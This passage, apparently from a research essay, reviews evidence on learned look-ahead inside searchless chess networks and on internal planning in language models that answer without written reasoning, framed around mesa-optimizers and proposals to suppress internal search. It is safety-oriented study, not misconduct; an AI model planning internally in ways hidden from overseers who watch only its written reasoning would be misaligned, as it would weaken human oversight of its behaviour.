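The opponent is to move in s′, so 1 − v(s′) is the expected score of the player who has just moved. If that player's expected score was 0.50 before the move and the opponent's is 0.42 after it, the player's score has risen to 0.58. The advantage is 0.08, so training makes the move more likely. With this signal alone, the network came to play almost the same opening moves every time. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that had a substantial probability in the original network.

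Puzzle accuracy rose by one point, to 94.9%, and accuracy on forced mates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. The highest-rated version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo points, though part of that gain comes from picking the best of many runs. So taking search out of this last stage of training did no harm and may have helped a little. However, Monroe and colleagues had already trained their network for six million steps on games played with search, and they used the penalty to keep the new network close to what the original had learned from those games.

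The corrected mistakes show how much the network still depended on that earlier training. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. Self-play corrected 29% of the mistakes where the right move had been the network's second choice, but none of the 390 where the network had given the right move a probability below 5%. Training without search therefore mostly promoted moves that the network had already learned to rank near the top by imitating a search. The study did not include a network that had never learned from search, which would have started without such a ranking.

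Miłosz and colleagues also trained a control from the same original network for the same number of steps, but on puzzle solutions instead of self-play. Its accuracy on puzzles it had not trained on rose to 96.8%, the largest gain in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points and it scored only 22% in a match against the original. They attribute the fall to training on a fixed set of positions that the network would not necessarily reach in its own games.

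The control improved by three percentage points on puzzles but became much worse at playing games, so the effect of removing search is hard to express as a single number. Studies of look-ahead inside chess networks rely heavily on puzzles, so the effects they find may not carry over to whole games.

### Ratings depend on the opponents

Ratings also have a weakness, since they depend on the opponents. The largest network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,895 against humans on Lichess but 2,299 against bots, and they suggest three possible reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, whereas bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

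Comparing a rating earned against bots with one earned against humans can make a loss in strength look like a gain. Stockfish, with the time limit that Ruoss and colleagues used for their labels, is rated 2,713 against bots on Lichess. The searchless network trained on those labels is rated 2,895 against humans, which would make it appear 182 points stronger than Stockfish. In the engine tournament that included both, Stockfish finished 412 points ahead.

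Keeping to one pool avoids that mistake, but the size of the cost still depends on the pool. Ruoss and colleagues rated an older Leela network with and without tree search in two settings:

| Leela Chess Zero | Engine tournament | Bots on Lichess |
|---|---|---|
| With tree search, 400 rounds per move | 2,858 | 2,620 |
| No tree search, best position after one move | 2,418 | 2,318 |
| No tree search, top move from one evaluation | 2,292 | 2,224 |
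| Cost, from the first row to the third | 566 | 396 |

The network and the amount of search are the same in both columns, but the rating loss from removing search is 566 points in the tournament and 396 on Lichess. These gaps give the searchless player an expected score of about 0.04 and 0.09 per game, respectively. The loss also depends on which searchless player is used. For the player in the second row, it is 440 points in the tournament and 302 on Lichess. AlphaZero lost 693 points in the same tournament when it played its top move without search, and 478 when it compared the positions after each legal move.

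The newer ratings also depend on the older ones. Ruoss and colleagues anchored their tournament scale by setting their largest network's rating to 2,299, its rating against bots. Monroe and colleagues used that figure to place Chessformer at 2,374, and Miłosz and colleagues then reused the 2,374. An error in the first figure would shift all these ratings equally, so it would not change the differences within each tournament.

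Even within one pool, a rating difference may not predict the result of a match. As Jones notes, the Elo system assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C, which isn't always true. One of the fine-tuned networks in *Beyond Search-Imitation* had practically the same rating as the original but scored 53% against it over 1,000 games. A direct match between the versions with and without a change is therefore a safer way to measure how much the change weakens a network than subtracting their ratings. A very one-sided match, though, shows little more than that one version nearly always wins.

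### Moving search from play into training

The MuZero experiments by Hamrick and colleagues varied search in training separately from search in play, which none of these chess comparisons does. Most of the drop in performance in those experiments came from restricting search in training, and even the most restricted version looked one step ahead when producing training targets. Removing search from every stage could therefore cause a larger drop.

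When Hamrick and colleagues limited search during training to two moves ahead, the resulting networks still did reasonably well when tested without search, even in Sokoban and small-board Go. The networks could still have learned to look further than two moves ahead, since the conclusions of shallow searches can build up over many rounds of training.

MuZero's training may also encourage internal look-ahead in a way that ordinary imitation doesn't. One part of the network converts the agent's observations into an internal state, and another predicts how each action will change that state. Training adjusts both parts together to predict rewards, values and move choices several steps ahead. When search is off, the agent chooses actions directly from the internal state, without the part that predicts changes. But the internal state may still contain information about the future, because it was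 trained to support those predictions. Hamrick and colleagues did not look for such information or restrict what the network could compute, so their results distinguish two uses of external search but do not measure internal search.

They also tested whether search during play can make up for what a network has not learned. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Tree search with an exact simulator helped somewhat, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores still levelled off well below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved. Strong play without search thus depends on things the network has learned that a search program can't easily replace.

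Jones found that in the board game Hex, ten times the training computation makes up for about 15 times less search during play. Jones's agents normally searched 64 positions per move, so at that rate, cutting the search to a single position would require about 34 times as much training computation to keep the same strength.

In Elo, the same loss from removing the 64-position search would be roughly 770 points, because each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points while agents were still improving. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that a constant Elo gain per tenfold increase means playing strength grows as a power of computation. If a player twice as strong as the opponent is defined as one who scores two points out of three, Jones's figure implies that strength is proportional to computation to the power of 1.25. *AlphaZero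 Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports power laws of this kind, at least over part of the range, in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers. Within one game, such a law lets researchers convert a rating loss into the extra training needed to recover it.

But all of Jones's agents used the 64-position search in training. A longer training run meant more games in which search improved the moves, and a larger network learned from the same kind of games. The 34-fold increase therefore makes up for the lack of search in play while using much more search in training. It would not apply to a developer who had no search program to train with.

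## Look-ahead inside chess networks that play without search

Using a searchless network as a stand-in for one without internal search assumes that nothing like search happens inside it during play. Researchers have tested this assumption most closely on the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. That network looks ahead in some positions even with the tree search switched off, so the assumption is unsafe for at least one strong searchless player. It is much harder to establish how much of the network's strength comes from looking ahead.

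### Future moves in the activations

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first direct evidence of look-ahead inside such a network. It studied a Leela network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

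In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move only makes sense because of the rook move that follows. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its choice of g6 should depend on information about h4.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

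- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of the player's moves a probability above 10%.
- Leela's network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. This selection makes look-ahead easier to find, but it means the results don't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. It also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47% of the original set.

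The main experiment was a form of activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, so that Leela's network no longer favored the correct move but the smaller network's output hardly changed. They then ran Leela's network on the original board while replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board. If the correct move became less likely, the replaced activations had held information the network needed.

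They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move. This averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

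The information also has to get from h4 to g6, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. This head has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. In over 10% of puzzles, cutting only the connection between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 (a drop of 1.5 takes a probability from 50% to 18%). Cutting the other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. In the puzzles where the single cut did little, the information may have taken another route, or the network may have relied less on look-ahead.

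Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the 360 heads link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. If the follow-up is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook there would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the follow-up's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would move there. They used puzzles whose best line continues after the follow-up, so there were still consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

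Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the follow-up would land. The probe takes the first move's landing square as given and assigns each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

Here h_y and h_1 are the activations on square y and on the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. It was correct in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The 92% partly reflects the choice of puzzles, since each had one clearly best line and the network had solved all of them.

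The probe shows that the network represents the follow-up, and the patching and cutting experiments show that it uses this information. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues note that the searchless network from Ruoss and colleagues has a similar design and strength. It may look ahead too, but Jenner and colleagues did not test it.

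### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, again counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth. Probes predicted later moves less accurately, and accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than with a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle.

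The size of the effect depended heavily on the position. It was strong when the opponent had just captured on the square where the player's previous move had landed and the fifth move went somewhere else. There was almost no effect when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues found was especially important in lines ending in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in lines without checkmate.

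This dependence makes it harder to tell look-ahead from pattern recognition. The network could have learned "sacrifice on g6, then rook to h4" as a single pattern that includes the mating square. However, Cruz found that the layer-12 head responded to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it came early or late in the line, and the heads that follow piece movements also look like reusable parts. It seems most likely that the network uses a mixture of general machinery and specific tactical patterns. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

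Cruz also tested whether the network handles more than one line. In 609 puzzles, the network gave two first moves a probability of around 50% each, and the lines they began used different squares. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so both follow-ups influenced the decision.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) examines a stronger Leela network called BT4. In single forward passes, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. Lin and colleagues trained simpler substitutes for the network's attention and feed-forward layers. Each approximates the original layer's output with 30 active features per square, out of 16,384 available. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opponent's rook covers this square".

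For each of the network's top two moves, they selected the 100 features whose removal most changed that move's probability. They then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either set.

| Positions | Average overlap | Approximate number shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Network strongly favours one move | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top two moves nearly tied | 8.39% | 15 |
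| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |

Features in one move's set also affected each other far more than they affected features in the other set. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same set by 67.1% on average and those in the other set by 1.8%.

Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. We would expect separate sets of features if the network examined several lines side by side, but a separate collection of heuristics for each move could also produce them, especially as the design scores each move from its own pair of squares. One of their case studies does connect a pathway to look-ahead. In a position with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4, features for the rook's attack on h4 were active and influenced the activations on g6. The substitutes reproduce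 the original layers imperfectly, so these pathways leave out some of the computation.

In another case, BT4 missed a checkmate in one move. It gave the mating queen capture a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that marked White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had overvalued a defensive consideration.

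### Playing strength layer by layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. At each layer, numbered from zero, they switched off everything that later layers added and passed the remaining activations to the part of the network that outputs moves. This gave them a series of players, which they entered in a tournament. They set the rating scale using an older Leela player rated 2,292 without tree search.

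| Policy read out after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 points, but this gain doesn't isolate the value of look-ahead. Look-ahead may contribute to it, since a head in layer 12 moves information about the follow-up move to the first move's square. But the readout removes everything those layers do, including any pattern recognition and the conversion of activations into a form the output can use. It also leaves some look-ahead in place, since patching the follow-up's square already had a large effect in layer 10.

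The 1,117 figure is also not an estimate of how well a network could play on heuristics alone. Training never required layer 11 to produce good moves by itself, and a network that could not look ahead would learn to spread its heuristics across all 15 layers.

### Solutions that later layers override

In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these puzzles, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding correct moves had been played. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

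The look-ahead itself seemed to work normally. Patching the follow-up's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and probes could predict that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. One test compared the effect of patching the squares of later moves with that of patching a random square. By that measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the overridden puzzles where the test could be applied.

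To find out what was overriding the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues scored each layer's preferred moves with terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, such as king safety and threats. Later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. The researchers then steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations during the forward pass. The most effective vector reduced the weight the network put on limiting the opponent's threats. Added at layer 13, it recovered 71.7% of the overridden puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the vector or its strength.

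Steering also helped on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, raising the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had missed without steering, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The gain may be specific to puzzles, which reward sacrifices more often than ordinary positions do.

The network did not learn its preference for safety from a training target that favoured the wrong moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the overridden puzzles, it visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of them. The network had probably never trained on these positions, and it applied a preference that works well elsewhere.

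The network looks ahead on these puzzles but still gets them wrong, so removing its look-ahead would not lower its score on them. Steering raised the score, though it was not designed to improve look-ahead. Detecting look-ahead, even look-ahead that affects the output probabilities, is therefore not enough to estimate how much performance depends on it.

The size of a patching effect also doesn't show whether the network would play a different move. On the solved puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the network's median probability for the correct move was about 80%. The average log-odds reduction that Jenner and colleagues found, 1.88, would lower that to about 37%. The network would still play the correct move unless another move's probability was then above 37%.

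Sandmann and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence in 2,068 overridden puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the look-ahead connection in layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for cutting the strongest other connection in that head. When they also cut a layer 13 connection that partly backs up the one in layer 12, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the corresponding control. They treat these as lower bounds because the same information can reach the first move's square in other ways.

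Turning such figures into a rating loss would require knowing how often these positions come up in games and how bad the replacement moves are. Suppose cutting look-ahead makes a network miss the right move in 30% of critical positions, and each miss loses half a point. Against an equal opponent, one critical position per game would reduce the expected score from 0.50 to 0.35, a loss of about 108 Elo points. With one critical position every 20 games, the loss would be about five points. Both invented cases fit the same finding about the network's internals. They also assume that look-ahead is removed after training, which could weaken a network more than training it without look-ahead from the start.

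### Whether this look-ahead is search

Following a single line is arguably not search, since search means comparing alternatives. A network might examine one promising sacrifice and, if it fails, play a safe move without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues claim to have found look-ahead, but say they did not test whether the network compares different lines.

The evidence is strong for two of the four properties used earlier to grade internal search, representation and causation, at least in the selected puzzles. It is weaker for comparison. Cruz found that damaging one line's follow-up made the other line's first move more likely, but the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so lowering one move's score automatically raises the probabilities of the others. The two lines may therefore compete only at the final step, when the network turns scores into probabilities. Even so, scoring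 two moves partly by what follows them and playing the higher-scoring one would be a narrow form of search. The experiments don't establish how many lines the network can handle this way.

There is no comparable evidence for an internal objective. The obvious candidate is the network's estimate of the game's result. In the overridden puzzles, this estimate gave the player to move an average winning chance of 21.6%. After the correct move was played, the same player's estimated chance rose to an average of 75.6%. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network had chosen. The network therefore represented the winning continuation but evaluated it less accurately than it could evaluate the resulting position in a separate forward pass. An external program that tries both moves and compares the estimates would usually correct the mistake.

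The objection therefore holds against calling Leela's network a mesa-optimizer, but removing external search is still a poor proxy for suppressing internal search, because a network that looks ahead along even one line is not relying on heuristics alone. A ban that covers only the comparison of plans against an explicit objective might leave most of this look-ahead in place.

### Look-ahead despite a built-in search program

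Leela's developers intended this network to work with tree search, and it learned from the results of an earlier network's searches, but it still learned to look ahead. This counts against a strong version of Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion, that building search in by hand would prevent internal search from developing by making it unnecessary.

The evidence from Leela counts less against the actual proposal, in which the network supplies only the objective for the search. Leela's network also suggests moves, and training it to predict the results of searches directly rewards look-ahead. Training a network only to evaluate positions would reward look-ahead less, although noticing a forced checkmate would still improve its evaluations. Built-in search may also have reduced the network's look-ahead without eliminating it. Testing that would require a similar network trained without search.

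Sandmann and colleagues provide some evidence that external search can make up for a network's poor choice of moves. They ran the full Leela engine on the overridden puzzles with different limits on the number of positions searched. One version of the search used the network's final move probabilities, and the other used those read out at layer 13, before most of the overriding happens.

| Positions searched | Solved with final probabilities | Solved with layer-13 probabilities |
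|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Both versions used position evaluations from the full network, and the difference between them shrinks from 43.7 percentage points to 0.2 as the search grows. An engine with enough search might therefore lose little from a ban if losing look-ahead only made the network's suggested moves worse. But a network that could not look ahead might also evaluate positions less accurately, and the tree search relies on those evaluations to correct bad suggestions.

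## Language models that answer without written reasoning

In a language model, written reasoning plays the role of a chess engine's search program. Researchers can forbid a model to write anything before its answer, but it may still plan internally, so its score doesn't necessarily show what it can do without planning. Some researchers have argued that a model could not plan under these conditions. Kambhampati and colleagues, quoted in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), hold that a system that spends constant time on each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

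Forbidding written reasoning restricts only the model's output. The model still runs all its layers on every token of the prompt, so it can still do any planning it has learned to do in its activations.

### Search written out as text

The word "internal" has caused some confusion. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, compared what it called external and internal search in a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained only on text records of board games. For external search, a Monte Carlo tree search program called the model. For internal search, the team trained the model on search trees converted to text, so that it wrote out moves, replies and evaluations by itself before naming its choice. This internal search is written reasoning, not search in the activations.

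The tree search program improved the model's chess as follows:

| Search program | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 rounds per move | 2,988 |
| 500 rounds per move | 3,131 |
| 2,000 rounds per move | 3,209 |

Play also improved when the model wrote out larger trees. The ratings are approximate, because Schultz and colleagues tied them to a scale for fast games, and the versions with tree search are too slow to play at that speed.

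Even the version in the first row compares moves in writing. It lists the legal moves in a position with an estimated chance of winning for each, then plays the move with the best estimate. The 286-point gap between the first and last rows therefore measures the gain from adding a tree search to a model that already searches one move deep in text. Removing the list too would still leave whatever the network computes in its activations, which Schultz and colleagues did not examine.

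### Computation without written reasoning

A model can use extra tokens even when they contain no reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also included meaningless filler, such as numbers counting up from one. Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models released before 2024.

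Each filler token gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token it produces carries information from the last layer back to the first. Filler tokens are fixed in advance, so they can't do this. They allow more parallel computation without lengthening the chain of sequential steps. A score "without reasoning" depends on how much of this parallel computation the prompt allows.

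The extra computation can be reasoning that involves no planning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first represents Texas, then uses that representation to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. These two steps involve no future action and no choice between options, so a model could do a lot of such reasoning under a ban on internal planning.

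### How far ahead a model can plan in one pass

To measure planning separately, researchers need a task that a model can't solve in other ways. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections and names the node at the end of one branch. The model has to name the first node on the path from the centre to that node. All the branches look the same from the centre, so a model that doesn't trace the connections can only guess.

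The number of nodes on each branch sets the depth of the problem. At depth two, the answer is the node next to the target, so the tests started at depth three. Xu and colleagues trained models on one depth at a time and gave them the correct answers but no intermediate steps. They could not train GPT-5.4, so they put solved examples in its prompt and switched off its written reasoning.

| Model | Greatest depth above chance |
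|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples only | 7 |

A depth counts here if the model clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches, even if it didn't solve most problems at that depth. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may reach greater depths.

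When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to trace the branch backwards in writing, the models solved problems of depth 20, the greatest depth tested, after only 20 training updates. Written reasoning clearly helps a lot on this task. But models' success without it, up to depth five or seven, also comes from planning, done internally, because heuristics can't beat guessing here.

We can therefore calculate what a network without internal planning would score, which we can't do from the chess comparisons. An idealised model might solve every graph up to depth five in a single pass and every graph up to depth 20 in writing. With ten branches, guessing is right 10% of the time. A model that can write but can't plan internally would still succeed by looking up one connection at a time and writing it down.

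| | Depth 5 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and internal planning | 100% | 100% |
| Written reasoning only | 100% | 100% |
| Internal planning only | 100% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of forbidding written reasoning | 0 points | 90 points |
| Cost of suppressing internal planning in a model that can't write | 90 points | 0 points |

Using the drop in score from forbidding written reasoning as a proxy for the value of internal planning produces opposite errors in the last two rows. At depth five, the proxy puts that value at zero, although a model that can't write depends on internal planning for its whole advantage over guessing. At depth 20, the proxy puts the value at 90 points, although the model can't plan internally at that depth. The example also makes the two kinds of planning perfect substitutes at depth five, since a model that can write loses nothing when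 it can't plan internally.

Heuristics often work on ordinary tasks, so a model that planned neither in writing nor internally would still do much better than chance. How much better is unknown, and a test that only forbids written reasoning can't measure it.

The successful models may not be searching in the strict sense. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the connections between the target and the centre and moved backwards along them from layer to layer. A network that follows one branch back from its end never has to compare that branch with the others. On graphs with two branches, however, attention was spread evenly, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the network may try one branch and choose the other if the first fails.

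The depth limits also depend on training. Models trained at depth five still beat guessing at depth eight, although models trained directly on depths six to eight learned nothing. Evidently, the networks could carry out a longer trace than they could learn from final answers alone. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to trace at least 15 steps in one pass because their training mixed easy and hard problems. The performance lost to a ban on internal planning depends on the best network allowed to plan internally, so the limits in the first table could understate the value of internal planning.

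### Planning a rhyme

Path-finding is an artificial task, and the models in those tests had mostly trained for it. Rhyming verse provides evidence from ordinary writing. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write this by improvising until the end of the line and then choosing a word that fits, which is roughly what the researchers expected to find.

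Like Lin and colleagues in their work on chess, they built a more readable substitute for part of the network, this time with 30 million features. They used it to trace which features led to "rabbit", then tested the result by changing activations in the original model. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" and dropped the comparison with a starving animal. In 25 other poems, they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a sentence that fit the word, such as one about a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of change worked only at the line break.

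Haiku's output contains no written plan, and a test that forbids written reasoning would leave this mechanism intact. The two candidate words suggest that Haiku might be searching, but the experiments don't show that it works out what each word would lead to and compares the results. Rhyme and topic might just activate "rabbit" more strongly than "habit". As with the look-ahead in Leela's chess network, there is good evidence that the network represents future options and that these representations affect its output, but only weak evidence that it compares them.

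It is also unclear how often models plan this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the substitute model may have lacked the right features. Their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their cases to prove that a mechanism exists, not to estimate how common it is.

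### Small models and the word "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their definition requires both forward planning, which produces the future word, and backward planning, which makes the text leading up to that word fit it. Requiring backward planning rules out cases where the model represents the answer early but doesn't use it to choose the words before it. For example, a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

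The simplest task is choosing the article in prompts like the one about the accountant. All the models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. The two smallest always preferred "a", so they failed whenever the noun needed "an". Performance on "an" improved steadily with model size, and the largest model got more than 80% of these cases right.

The smaller models can often compute the word but fail to choose earlier words that fit it. In a similar task about how many dogs remain, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute the answer, one, but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

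To test causation, Hanna and Ameisen found features tied to the planned noun and set them to zero. This made the models worse at choosing "an" and had almost no effect on "a". Where a model had failed, multiplying the same features by five greatly improved its choice of "an", but multiplying random features did not help. The planning features were therefore useful mainly where the usual choice was wrong. The intervention also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they already had part of the mechanism.

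These ablations come closer than a ban on written reasoning to measuring the performance lost by suppressing learned internal search, because they remove something that resembles a plan. They still don't show how much worse a network would perform if it were trained without one. A network that could not represent "accountant" in advance might learn that "an" tends to follow talk of financial records, an ordinary heuristic that might work nearly as well.

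The same models planned much less when they wrote verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the largest model completed about 60% with a proper rhyme. The need to rhyme usually had little effect on how it began the second line. Near the end of that line, the model retrieved the sound it had to match from the first line.

Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the largest model switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning. If the model also planned backward, it should have changed the words before the rhyme to suit it. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered lines and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the altered lines suited that rhyme no better than the originals.

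The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features while the models continued children's stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. But these features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

### Information that a model has but does not use

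Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about small models. They tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they computed the average difference in activations between opening lines ending in one sound and those ending in the other, then added it to the activations at the end of a new opening line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed.

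They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so some information about the rhyme must have shaped the rest of the second line. In a question-answering task, adding the activations for a different noun also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all the models.

The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, which pushed it towards the new rhyme regardless of the preceding words and could hide a small contribution from them. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test is more sensitive. However, the average difference between lines ending in "rain" or "pain" and lines ending in "brick" or "trick" may carry meaning as well as sound. A model could then write about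 rain because of the topic and end up near the right rhyme without planning for it.

It is also unclear what the steering changes. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two Gemma models. Steering at the last word may simply change the network's record of which sound to match, which the network could then use much later, as Qwen appears to do.

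In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, the line break held more information about this word than the positions after it did. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight words or word parts ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the information seems specific to verse.

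They then copied activations from a line with a different rhyme and checked whether the second line changed to match the new rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that did so with the activations replaced in every layer.

| Largest model in each family | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 85% | 67% |
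| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma relied on the information at the line break. Around layer 30, five attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and this copy then guides the rest of the line. In the smaller models of all three families, replacing activations at the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7% of lines. These results come from only five pairs of opening lines, but the difference between Gemma and the others is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

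In Llama and Qwen, removing the information that the probes found at the line break would presumably do little harm, since the models hardly use it. The results don't rule out planning elsewhere in these models. Ma and Rui tested only one kind of verse, and a network that uses the last word throughout the line might still choose earlier words to suit the rhyme.

A similar caution applies to evidence that language models keep track of several options. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through graphs with two correct routes and one decoy. They compressed the activations into short codes and measured how much information these codes held about each route before the model wrote anything. When the model took one correct route, the codes held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about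 the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to about 1.5.

We would expect a network that compares plans to keep an unused solution available, but this would also happen if the network marked every node that leads to the goal and then followed any marked route. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they can't tell whether the unused route affects the choice. They also found that the amount of planning depends on the task. In an artificial language with mostly local rules, the information about later choices fell to about a fifth within ten tokens, whereas in path-finding it remained high and sometimes peaked beyond the next step.

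### Growth with scale

So far, researchers have found planning in language models over a few words, a line of verse or a handful of steps through a graph. It appears in some models and tasks but not in others that look similar. On this evidence, suppressing planning might do little harm to most of what these models write.

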